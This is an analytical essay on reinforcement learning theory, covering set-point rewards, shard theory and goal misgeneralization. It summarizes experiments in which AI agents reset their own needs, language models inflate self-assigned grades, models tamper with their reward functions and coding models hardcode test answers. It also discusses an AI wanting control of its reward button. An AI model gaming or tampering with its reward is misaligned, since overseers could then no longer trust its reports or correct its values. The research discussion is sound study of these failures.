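Metoyer tested small networks on a choice much like the forager's. In DoorKey, a grid-world puzzle, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer the agent takes. The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need has a set point of zero, starts at 0.5 and grows at every step. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 0.75.

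The agent observes all three needs, and PPO trains it on the reward for the goal plus the fall in drive. One of the agent's seven actions does nothing in some runs and sets all the needs to zero in others.

Agents learned to solve the puzzle in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second puzzle, the reset cut the number of successful runs from 20 out of 20 to none.

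The reward totals don't fit the explanation that the agents chose reward over the task, although their behavior looks like a clear case of it. Because of the ceiling on drive reduction, an agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 per episode. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route that earned at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and then going to the goal. The trained agents earned about 0.7, whereas a reward maximizer would have reached the goal to earn more.

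The agents' limited view can't explain the failure. They saw only a small area in front of them, whereas Metoyer calculated those routes after the experiments with full knowledge of each layout. But the agents without a reset had the same view and usually solved the puzzle, and an agent with a reset is free not to use it.

The agents hadn't learned to rely on the reset either. Their choices among the seven actions were close to random. An agent acting at random would use the reset on about 14% of steps. These agents typically used it on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 27% or 19% when needs grew faster, depending on a training setting. Metoyer therefore concludes that PPO failed to learn the task, rather than that it learned to tamper.

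Part of the reason may be that the reset removes most of the reward that guides the agent through the first stages of the puzzle. Picking up the key and opening the door normally earn reward by reducing the drive, but they earn almost none if the agent's needs are already near zero. This can't be the full explanation, because in one comparison agents with no needs, rewarded only for reaching the goal, solved the puzzle in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a reset solved it in 1 of 20.

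Adding a small penalty for each reset changed the result. All 20 runs solved the puzzle with a penalty of 0.1, and three did with a penalty of 0.01. In a simplified version of the puzzle with the same slow growth of needs, the best policy gained only 0.012 from being able to reset. So being able to reset ruined the agent's training, even though it would have been almost worthless to a perfect reward maximizer.

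In DoorKey, agents also learned to repeat an action that reduced part of their drive, even though it lost them reward. When needs grew very quickly and there was no reset, the agents in at least nine of ten runs kept picking up and dropping the key, which relieved one need while the other two rose almost to their maximum. In a later check, nine of these agents earned an average of −0.94 per episode, although every layout had a route worth at least 0.97. The behavior did not persist in the second puzzle.

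These results are evidence against the idea that training on a set-point reward reliably produces a reward maximizer, at least for small networks trained with PPO. They are weaker evidence about what the agents did value. The needs existed only as numbers in the program, and the reset changed the same numbers that the agent observed and the reward formula used. An agent that valued low needs for their own sake would therefore also have had a reason to press the reset.

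### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trace the word "wireheading" to a 1954 study by Olds and Milner, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking natural rewards such as food.

A hungry rat that does this gets no energy from it, so its behaviour is hard to explain if it values only the state of its body. This behaviour is some of the best evidence that a creature with real needs can come to prefer something close to the reward signal. But the rat had already experienced the stimulation, and each dose could strengthen whatever it had just done. Turner's account also predicts this, since it allows for an agent that stumbles on its reward button and then keeps pressing it. The experiment doesn't show that the rat ate for the sake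 of a brain signal before it had the electrode, or that a rat would seek out an electrode it had never used.

### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting gave language models direct control over their reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on judging whether film reviews were positive, on single-digit arithmetic and on summarizing news articles in one sentence. Each run used REINFORCE with a baseline and lasted 500 rounds.

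In the control condition, the model answered and an external score was the reward. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model answered and then graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the external score was the reward. The Selfgrade and Honest conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

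The difference was largest for summaries. With Llama in the Selfgrade condition, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and by about 0.55 in the Honest condition. Part of each gap may reflect the choice of scale, because the external score measured how much a summary's wording overlapped with a reference summary, and a decent summary can score low on that measure. The 0.37 difference between the two gaps is therefore better evidence of the effect of reward than the full 0.92.

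Africa and Ting also prove that an agent like this does best to give itself the maximum reward. Suppose manipulation always earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns at most r, with r below 1. Manipulating now beats working now by at least 1 − r, because the agent can collect the maximum later in either case. This result concerns the best possible policy and assumes that manipulation is always available and always earns the maximum, which a drive-reduction reward would not allow.

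The experiment shows that training can teach a model to inflate its grades, but not that the model wants reward. A high grade was the rewarded output, so REINFORCE would make high grades more common even in a model with no concept of reward. One further test would be to tell the trained model that low grades would now earn more reward. If it kept giving high grades, it would have learned a habit, and if it switched at once, it might be following the reward.

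Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still answered about 75% of the problems correctly. Grading generously doesn't interfere with solving the problems, so there was no trade-off between the reward and the task.

### Specification gaming and reward optimization

Much of the disagreement about language models comes from the broad term "reward hacking". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) puts agents that exploit bugs to win video games under the same heading as agents that tamper with the sensor that counts their score. Turner separates two behaviors the term can cover. In specification gaming, the agent earns reward through an unintended solution to its task. In reward optimization, the agent tries to increase the reward signal as an end in itself.

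A coding model games its specification when it hardcodes the answers to a set of tests instead of writing the program the user asked for. It may be trying to get reward, pass the tests or look successful, or it may simply have learned that this kind of code tends to work. Turner thinks nearly everything people have observed in language models is specification gaming of this kind. Gwern concludes from the same behaviour that language models do optimize reward, and that this is why they hack it. The behaviour alone can't settle the question, because all these explanations are consistent with the same hardcoded answers.

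Attempts to change the reward function itself are more informative. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which Metoyer cites, Denison and colleagues trained language models in stages on tasks with exploitable scoring, then gave them the opportunity to modify their own reward function. The models sometimes did so, but in well under 1% of trials.

Some models did tamper, so specification gaming can generalize to interference with the reward process. But tampering was rare, and a model whose main goal was reward would presumably have tampered far more often. Turner counts this as support for his view. The support is weaker than it may seem, because a model could value reward and still fail to notice the opportunity to tamper, or expect to get into trouble for it.

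The model's written reasoning doesn't resolve the matter either. Turner lists several things a model could mean when it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward". It might be using "reward" loosely for doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI systems. It might want reward as a means to some other goal, or for its own sake. The reward-maximizer account predicts only the last of these.

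### Turner's revision and his test

Turner has since changed his mind about part of his argument. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to develop early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent wouldn't yet have a concept of reward at that stage. That may hold for a forager that starts with random weights. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it can have thoughts about reward from the first update. By Turner's reasoning, training can then strengthen those thoughts.

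Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for two other reasons. A model may learn from its training text that clever AI systems always pursue reward, and then act as it predicts a clever AI system would. Turner also thinks giving language models particular priorities has proved easier than he expected, so a developer who wanted a model to prioritize reward could probably make it do so. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer by itself.

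He has set out what evidence would prove him wrong. A published experiment would have to give a trained system a clear choice between increasing the reward signal without completing the task and completing the task without increasing the signal. The system would have to choose the signal more than 70% of the time across a variety of tasks. This preference would have to come from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the signal, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

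Another prediction is about where the preference comes from. To refute it, researchers would also have to show that the preference came from reinforcement learning rather than from stories about misbehaving AI. They could repeat the result with a model that had never read about AI, remove the model's stereotypes of bad AI and show that the preference remained, or use some other credible analysis.

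None of the experiments described here meets these conditions. The self-grading models never had to choose between reward and a correct answer, and Denison's models rarely tampered. Metoyer's agents had a way to reduce their drive without doing the task, but they could have earned more reward by doing both.

Turner's test is narrower than his definition of a reward optimizer because it requires the system to interfere with the signal. An agent could fit the definition by choosing every action because it expected reward, but never tamper because it had no means to or expected to be caught. The test would not count it as a reward optimizer. One example would be a forager that valued only the reward number, in a field with no wedge and no access to the program.

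## What does training build when the same act is rewarded or punished according to need?

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, is his account of what training builds instead of a reward maximizer. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), illustrates the theory with a friendship. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. With enough repetition, the person develops a friendship shard, which influences decisions in similar situations. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, describes shard theory as focusing on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

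Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, explains how a shard might grow. A baby happens to get a lollipop onto its tongue, and the sugar triggers a reward. Credit assignment is crude, so it strengthens nearly everything that was active in the last half minute, including a response to a bright red disc in the middle of the baby's view. The baby is then more likely to reach out when it next sees a red disc. If crying later brings a red disc into view, the reward strengthens the crying too, and the two responses join into a chain. Random twitches also gain some strength, but they don't bring sugar reliably, so they never build into anything larger. Udell predicts that a simple learner will pick up many of the features that helped bring reward, rather than just one.

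Unlike sugar, which rewards the baby every time, a berry rewards the forager only when its store is low, so it isn't obvious that training would build a shard for berries at all.

### The smallest possible policy

Suppose the forager's only decision is whether to eat the berry in front of it. It receives one input, g, which is +1 when its store is below the set point and −1 when it is above. Eating earns a reward of g, and abstaining earns zero. The forager eats with probability

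σ(b + w·g)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. The weight b is a general inclination to eat, and w determines how much the gauge changes that inclination. Both start at zero, so at first the forager eats half the time, whatever the gauge reads.

After each choice, REINFORCE moves each weight in proportion to the reward and to that weight's effect on the log-probability of the chosen action. When the forager eats with probability p, that effect is 1 − p for b and (1 − p)g for w. With p at one half, the four possible cases are:

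| Gauge | Action | Reward | Push on b | Push on w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Eat | +1 | +½ | +½ |
| Low | Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | Eat | −1 | −½ | +½ |
| High | Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If low and high readings are equally common, each case comes up a quarter of the time. The average push is then 0 on b and ¼ on w, so training strengthens the tendency to eat when the gauge is low but not the tendency to eat in general.

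A berry is present in all four cases, so a response to redness alone would cancel out, as b does. Crude credit assignment therefore doesn't leave this forager with a plain liking for berries. But the cancellation depends on the balance of readings, and a forager that was nearly always hungry would also acquire a general inclination to eat.

### Two tendencies and no set point

Whether the forager eats depends on b + w when the gauge is low and on b − w when it is high. An update after a low reading changes b and w by the same amount, so b − w is unchanged. An update after a high reading changes them by opposite amounts, so b + w is unchanged. Nothing the forager learns while hungry therefore affects what it does when full. The policy consists of two separate tendencies, one to eat when low and one to abstain when high, although it looks like a single rule. A larger network shares many weights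 between situations, so its tendencies would interfere with each other more.

Neither tendency includes the set point, 60. In this example, the designer has already sorted the readings into low and high. A forager that receives the raw reading has to learn where to switch from eating to abstaining. With ten-unit berries, the best place is about 55, where eating a berry earns zero reward. A network could therefore regulate its energy well by switching at 55, without representing the set point.

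Bigger berries would distinguish a forager that represents the target from one that has only a learned switch. Suppose each berry now holds 20 units and the forager's store is at 52, which is 8 units below the target. Eating would take the store to 72, which is 12 units above it. A forager that represented the target and the size of the berry would wait until its store fell to 50, while one with only a learned switch would eat at once. Training on many sizes of berry should favour a representation of the target, because a separate switch for every size would be a clumsy way to get the same result.

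A similar question arises about how the body regulates fat. In the discussion under Millidge's *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a post about how animals adjust their goals to their needs, one commenter describes a loop involving leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. When fat is low, leptin is low too, so certain neurons in the hypothalamus become more active, and the animal eats more and saves energy until its fat recovers. The commenter sees no set point in this loop, and nothing that subtracts the actual level from a target. A reply calls this mostly a matter of wording, since one can say that the neurons implicitly expect a certain level of leptin. The two descriptions predict the same regulation under familiar conditions, but the forager's choice at 52 units shows that an explicit target and a pair of tendencies can lead to different behaviour.

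### Why learning slows once regulation works

The average push on w shrinks as w grows. At w = 3, the forager eats 95% of the berries it meets when low and 5% when high, and the average push has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.045. At w = 5, the push is below 0.007.

Under many rewards, learning slows once a policy makes the right choice, because little is left to correct. Under a set-point reward, it also slows because the drive changes only slightly while the forager stays within a few units of its target, and a critic that takes the gauge as input can predict most of those changes. The difference between actual and predicted reward is then close to zero, so the updates it multiplies are small.

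The forager's behaviour far from the set point may therefore date from early in its training, when it still regulated badly. Once it hovers between 55 and 65 units, it gets no further practice at 10 units. The slowdown also preserves whichever rule first regulates well. If the forager learns to respond to the gauge, and the gauge is accurate, later training is unlikely to add a response to stored energy itself. Udell expects a learner to pick up a wider range of proxies the longer it trains. Under a set-point reward, the agent should pick up most of these before it regulates well.

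### How the two formulas assign credit

The deviation penalty and the drive-reduction reward have the same best policy in an endless task, but they score single acts differently. Suppose a small berry takes the forager from 5 units below its set point to 4 units below. Eating it scores +1 under drive reduction and −4 under the deviation penalty. Not eating it would score 0 and −5, if we ignore the energy the forager burns.

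In both cases eating is better than abstaining by 1, and the average update is the same. The individual updates are not. With the forager equally likely to eat or abstain, the push on its inclination to eat in this situation is as follows:

| Reward | After eating | After abstaining | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Deviation penalty | −2 | +2.5 | +0.25 |
| Deviation penalty with a baseline of −4.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

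Without a baseline, the penalty discourages both eating and abstaining, and the forager learns to eat only because the penalty for abstaining is larger. With a baseline, experience of either act makes the forager more likely to eat.

This is a further difficulty for Turner's original claim that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, because here a result strengthens a tendency only if it is better than the baseline. The baseline must also depend on the forager's need. If it were fixed at −15, both eating and abstaining would count as successes at 5 units below the set point, and both would count as failures at 30 units below. The average update would still be right, but the forager would need far more experience to learn.

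The drive-reduction formula has a baseline of this kind built in, because it compares what happens with a future in which the drive never changes. With γ = 0.9, a forager that stayed 5 units from its target forever would collect a total penalty of −50, and one that moved to 4 units and stayed there would collect −40. Multiplying the improvement of 10 by 1 − γ gives 1, the drive-reduction reward for the move.

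The two formulas also lead a critic to very different predictions. Suppose a forager has berries close by and will end up hovering about 2.5 units from its target. Under the deviation penalty, the critic would predict about −25 if the store is at 60 and −30 if it is at 40, so the state near the set point gets the higher value. Under drive reduction, it would predict about −2.5 at 60 and +17 at 40, because a hungry forager near food has a large reduction in drive ahead of it.

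A planner that also counts the reward along the way would not make itself hungry on purpose, because it would lose 20 in reward by sinking from 60 to 40. But if training produced a cruder tendency to approach whatever the critic rates highly, the penalty-trained forager would be drawn to the set point, and the other forager would be drawn to being hungry near food. This is only a deduction from the formulas, but it suggests that two rewards with the same best policy could produce different values.

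### Changing rewards and sensed needs

We can also describe the forager as having a reward function that changes, with berries good under one version and bad under the other. Millidge finds it puzzling that animals can handle such changes. A trained policy compresses a great deal of experience with one reward function, so changing that function would seem to require retraining. Yet hunger changes the value of food several times a day, and animals adjust at once, even insects, which have no cortex to plan with.

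Millidge proposes learning a separate value prediction for each kind of reward and weighting the predictions by current need. For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their separate values. Suppose an animal predicts 4 units of food reward from going to the berries and 3 units of water reward from going to the stream. If thirst has a weight of 2 and hunger a weight of 1, the stream has the higher value, 6 to 4. If the weights swap, the berries have the higher value, 8 to 3, and the animal doesn't need to learn anything new.

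A reader asked why ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't teach an agent to seek food depending on whether its stomach is empty, since it can teach one to move a cart left or right depending on the cart's position. The reply was that it can, if the state the policy observes includes the body's needs, but that some animals respond sensibly to a need they have never felt before.

Another commenter generalized the reader's point. If a reward formula has parameters that change, the designer can pass them to the policy as inputs, and the policy will learn to act accordingly. It then makes no real difference whether we call them parameters of a changing reward function or facts about the world that matter to a fixed one. The commenter's example is a gambler with three slot machines whose odds change without warning. The gambler does badly after each change until experience reveals the new odds.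 The gambler would have the same problem if the odds stayed fixed but the machines paid out food, friendship and rest, and the gambler's bodily needs changed without the gambler feeling it. A light showing the current odds would help in the first case, just as a feeling of hunger would in the second.

The small policy confirms this. We can say that its reward for eating flips from +1 to −1 at the set point, or that the reward is always g. Both descriptions cover the same four cases, and w grows by the same amount under either. If the forager couldn't sense g, it could adjust only b. The average push on b would be zero under both descriptions, so the forager would keep eating half the berries it met.

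*The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (2025), a journal article on how food and fluids reinforce behaviour, argues that the traditional framework needs to be extended to explain the origin of reward signals that depend on the body's state. This is compatible with the commenter's argument, because the commenter takes the reward formula as given and asks only what a policy can learn from it.

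The equivalence doesn't guarantee that an agent will respond correctly to a need it has never experienced. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) describes a rule in rats that makes a plan attractive when it involves drinking sugar water and the rat feels thirsty. Rats learn this rule only by drinking sugar water while thirsty. The forager likewise learns w by eating at both kinds of reading.

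The commenter was also discussing only agents that learn without planning, and for planners the two descriptions can lead to different behavior. Suppose a forager at 40 units has to order berries for tomorrow, when it expects to be at 60. If it treats its need as a fact about the world, it will foresee that it won't be hungry and order none. If it treats its present hunger as part of its reward function and judges tomorrow by that function, it will order plenty. Current-RF optimization is a safeguard from Everitt and colleagues in which an agent judges the future by its present reward function. It would have this over-ordering as a side effect if the designer counted the agent's need as part of the function.

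### Would a reflective forager leave its gauge alone?

Turner argues that a capable agent might leave its reward button alone to protect what it already values. Udell's example of heroin is a human parallel, since most people avoid the drug because they foresee the craving it would create. Similarly, someone who dislikes their own egotism might turn down a prestigious law school because they expect it to make them more egotistical. It seems to follow that a forager with enough foresight would refuse to set its own gauge.

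But setting a gauge differs from taking heroin because, if the designer has frozen the forager's weights, a false reading can change only which tendencies are active, not the forager's values. Any reason to refuse would therefore have to come from what the forager expects to happen next, and that depends on which tendency is active when it judges.

Suppose the forager is at 40 units, and the low reading has activated a shard that favours plans with more eating. If the forager considers wedging the needle at 60, it can foresee that it would stop eating, so this shard would count against the plan. The same shard would favour wedging the needle at 20, because the forager would then keep eating indefinitely. At 80 units the other shard would be active, and it would favour a needle stuck at 90. At 60 units neither shard would be active, and nothing in the forager would weigh against any setting.

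So a forager made of these two shards might refuse the wedge that a reward maximizer would choose, yet accept another that is just as harmful. It regulates its energy only because the accurate gauge switches control from one shard to the other at the right moment, and neither shard motivates it to keep the gauge accurate.

People sometimes interfere with their own regulation in both directions. Millidge mentions bulimia, in which a person may quiet their hunger while absorbing few calories, and the perhaps apocryphal Romans who vomited at banquets to make room for more food. He considers such interference rare and points out that people seldom fight their basic drives directly. But he thinks many people would remove these regulatory loops if they could, to have pleasure without building up a tolerance.

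To refuse every false reading, the forager would need a value that stays active whatever the gauge reads, such as a concern for its stored energy or its survival. It would also have to understand that it relies on the gauge to protect what it values. Even then, it might want control of the gauge so that nobody else could falsify the reading. Pope similarly suggested that an AI would probably want to control the reward button to prevent unwanted changes to its values. The claim that a reflective agent would refuse is therefore plausible for false readings, if the agent has the right values, but doubtful for control of the gauge.

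A forager without foresight can't accept or refuse in this sense, but if it used the wedge by accident during training, it would be more likely to use it again when hungry. Metoyer's agents don't provide evidence of reflective refusal either, because nothing suggests that those small networks could foresee the consequences of resetting their needs.

### Objections to the shard account

Critics complain that nobody has defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding shards in a network. This matters for the forager because its policy has one formula and two independent tendencies, so whether it contains one shard or two depends on how we write it down. Turner has said that he later found evidence of multiple situational shards in a network trained to solve mazes. That would show that the idea can guide research before anyone defines it exactly, though it wouldn't settle how to count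 the forager's shards.

A vague definition also makes it easy to explain any behaviour after the fact by inventing a shard for it. Shard theory's defenders answer that the theory rules out any value that past rewards couldn't have built. They concede that this is hard to check in people, whose shards should depend sensitively on a lifetime of unrecorded rewards. It is much easier to check in a simulated forager, since the designer can log every berry and every update. Udell thought the research programme would probably fail, though he considered the competing accounts poorly supported too.

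Udell argues that a coherent agent could emerge from a collection of shards because capable shards would in effect bargain. If they bargained perfectly, the agent would act almost as if it were maximizing a single blended utility function. If they bargained badly, it might alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. A forager could have the same trouble if one shard made it eat below 62 units and another made it run off energy above 58. Between 58 and 62 it would do both and waste its berries. Removing the waste would give it something closer to a single goal of staying near 60, and its behaviour would then be hard to distinguish from that of an agent with one learned proxy. The shard account and the learned-proxy account therefore differ most for simple agents and may converge for capable ones.

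Another critic doubts that training on one narrow kind of reward would produce a capable agent. On this view, an agent rewarded only for steering towards diamonds would never learn to think very well, and the further rewards needed to teach it to think would give it further goals. The same doubt applies to extending the forager's arithmetic to an agent trained on thousands of tasks.

The objections from biology concern people and animals more than machines. Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out random and learn from experience, but twin studies suggest that genes influence many attitudes, including political ones. Turner replied that genes could do this by adjusting how the brain learns, without encoding any particular value, just as they presumably influence mathematical ability. Udell admits that if credit assignment is a simple, hardwired process, shard theory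 has no good explanation for why people seem to get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes.

Byrnes proposes that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond differently to the same expectation of salt, depending on whether the body lacks it. If so, part of an animal's sensitivity to its needs is unlearned and keeps working throughout its life. A forager with frozen weights has no equivalent, because its reward formula ran only during training. An animal could therefore start to want something the first time its body needed it, while the forager would have to rely on the tendencies it learned in training.

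## When would the agent value a correlate instead?

Many things predict reward in training besides the one the designer had in mind. On the learned-proxy account, a policy can learn to pursue any of them and keep pursuing it where it no longer predicts reward, even if the reward formula is exactly right. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent is still skilful in a new situation but uses its skill for the wrong end. A forager that walks past nourishing brown berries in search of red ones has misgeneralized its goal, whereas walking into a fence and staying there is a failure of skill.

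Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave early demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained networks. They argue that it occurs only if training is varied enough for the agent to acquire real skill and some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. They expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal or that occur more often. Redness fits this description for the forager, because its camera registers every berry in view, while energy arrives only after a bite. But redness predicts a penalty when the forager is full, so how much the forager comes to value it should depend on how often it was full during training.

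### A forager that is nearly always hungry

The average push on b, the forager's general inclination to eat, was zero when low and high readings were equally common. Suppose instead that food is scarce and the store is below its set point 90% of the time. At first the forager still eats half the berries it meets, and each meal moves b by ½, up if the reading is low and down if it is high. The average push on b is therefore (0.9 − 0.1) × ½ × ½ = 0.20. The average push on w, the weight that makes eating depend on the gauge, stays at 0.25 because meals at both kinds of reading raise w.

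This forager eventually learns to stop eating when it is full, but it gets nine times as much practice when it is hungry. By the time it eats 95% of the berries it meets when hungry, it still eats about a third of those it meets when full. Reducing that share to 5% takes nine times as much total training as reaching the 95% did.

If the store is always below the set point, the pushes on b and w are both 0.25, so the two weights grow equally and nothing in training distinguishes "eat" from "eat when low". When this forager is full for the first time, b and w cancel, and it eats half the berries it meets, as it would have before training.

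The gauge's half share depends on the size of the readings fed to the network. If the readings were +½ and −½ instead of +1 and −1, w would grow half as fast, and each unit of w would have half the effect. The gauge would then contribute a fifth of the hungry forager's inclination to eat. A forager that ate 95% of berries when hungry would eat 86% when full.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves the general result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralization. Skill doesn't remove the ambiguity. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that an agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned how it works, but they assume the agent's goal is given. A forager could know exactly what berries do to its store and still want to eat them when the store is full.

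The size of the rewards matters as well as their frequency. If the drive is squared distance, eating a berry at 52 units gives a reward of 60, and eating one at 82 units gives -540. One meal at 82 then offsets nine at 52, and the push on b falls back to zero even though the forager is hungry 90% of the time. But if the forager is usually at 20 units, each berry gives 700, and one meal at 82 offsets less than a tenth of the reward from nine meals at 20. A steep drive works against the fixed habit of eating if hunger in training was mild, but does little if hunger was severe.

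### Agents trained under scarcity

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one of the keys it has collected. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful, but test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed their reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the icons that displayed the keys it already held.

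The agent was rewarded for each chest, with no target, so this was not a set-point reward. But the agent needed only so many keys, and in training it never had that many, much as a forager in a famine never has all the berries it needs. Surplus keys only waste the agent's time, whereas surplus berries directly reduce the forager's reward. A set-point reward should therefore correct the error faster, provided surpluses occur in training.

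*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a closer analogue of the difference between "eat" and "eat when low". In its example, an agent gains 1 reward for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster hits it. The agent can also collect shields. Each shield destroys one monster on contact, so shields are useful only while monsters remain. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. When tested in 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

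The agent's behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters", just as the forager that was hungry 90% of the time falls between "eat" and "eat when low". Agents trained on 100-step episodes met stretches without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. The reward was also a running count with no set point.

The same confusion can arise without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?", even though the prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. Every example had included unknowns, so the examples fitted "always ask"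 as well as "ask when necessary".

In another of their experiments, the agent's own progress changed its situation. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. Its world never reset and it never stopped learning. At first it chopped so poorly that about ten trees were usually standing, and any improvement brought more reward. Then it became good enough to clear the trees completely, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to mostly spare the trees when six or fewer were standing and to chop readily when there were seven or more.

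This reward had no set point either, yet the agent learned to regulate the number of trees, using a switch much like the forager's at 55 units. So an agent can hold a quantity steady without having been trained on a set-point reward or having a set point as its goal.

The order of events matters for the forager too. A clumsy beginner is hungry even in a rich field, so its early training resembles a famine, and it has no surplus until it learns to forage well. If the designer froze the weights as soon as it had a surplus, the forager would keep overeating. The tree-chopping agent recovered because it was still learning and the trees could still grow back. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, agents drove the trees to extinction and could not recover.

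### A second cue that agrees with the gauge

Experience of surplus works against "always eat", but it doesn't touch cues that change along with the forager's need. Suppose the forager always wakes up hungry and is full by evening. Morning light then goes with a low reading and evening light with a high one. The forager now eats with probability

σ(b + w·g + c·m)

where m is +1 in the morning and −1 in the evening, and c is the weight on the light. If low and high readings are equally common, w and c both start with a push of 0.25 and stay equal throughout training. The forager regulates its energy well, and it has learned "eat in the morning" exactly as strongly as "eat when low". On a morning when its store happens to be full, the two cancel and it eats half the berries it meets.

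Now suppose the light and the gauge agree only 90% of the time. The initial push on c falls to 0.20, while the push on w stays at 0.25. These are the same numbers as in the scarcity calculation, because a general inclination to eat acts like a cue that always indicates hunger. For a forager that is hungry 90% of the time, such a cue is right 90% of the time.

The correction is just as slow. When the forager chooses correctly in 95% of the cases where the cues agree, it follows the gauge in only two-thirds of the cases where they conflict. Nine times as much training raises the second figure to 95%. The weight on the gauge, w, rises from about 1.8 to 4.2, but the weight on the light, c, stays at about 1.2. If the gauge then broke and read zero, the forager would eat 77% of the berries it met in the morning and 23% of those it met in the evening.

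A more strongly represented cue gains credit faster. If the light enters the network as +2 and −2, its weight grows twice as fast and each unit of weight has twice the effect, so its influence on behaviour grows four times as fast. With perfect agreement, a forager that eats 95% of berries when hungry would follow the light in 86% of later conflicts. With 90% agreement, training at first makes the forager more likely to follow the light in conflicts. When it chooses correctly in 97% of cases where the cues agree, it follows the light in about 81% of conflicts. It needs about four times as much training to follow the gauge as often as the light.

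The order in which the cues appear also matters. Suppose the forager had no gauge at first and learned to rely on the light, with c at 3. If the designer then installs a gauge that always agrees with the light, the push on w is only 0.045, because the forager already chooses correctly 95% of the time.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this effect in networks trained to classify examples. Once a network has learned one feature quickly, examples with that feature contribute little to further learning, so the network may never learn other features. In a simple demonstration, a slight shift in the training points made two classes separable by horizontal position alone. The network then ignored vertical position, and neither longer training nor several standard remedies changed that.

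Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the right answer from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They study cases in which networks rely too much on a feature that is more available but predicts less well. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the two properties are related, with a misleading feature's availability rising with the feature's correlation with the right answer. These three works concern classification, which involves no reward, so they support the forager's arithmetic only by analogy.

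### What trained agents follow when cues conflict

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a version where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin seems to have gained a little of the credit for the reward, alongside the position.

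The agent's critic, the part that predicts future reward, had learned a different proxy than its policy had. The predictions were highest at the end wall and hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot with the highest predicted reward. A forager's critic could likewise track one correlate of energy while its policy followed another, so the critic's predictions alone would not be enough to determine what the forager pursues.

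In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also used PPO to train agents on pictures of mazes, but shape tended to influence their agents more than colour. Which cue gains credit faster evidently depends on details of the pictures and the network, and it can't be predicted from the reward formula.

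Brown and Young studied these preferences on a much larger scale. They trained agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and retrained copies to reach another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict which object in a new pair the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, although nothing in training required the agents' preferences to be this consistent.

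The agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training during the second, even for features the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and the second goal's new feature much less, than they otherwise would have. We would expect this from the example of the forager whose gauge was installed late.

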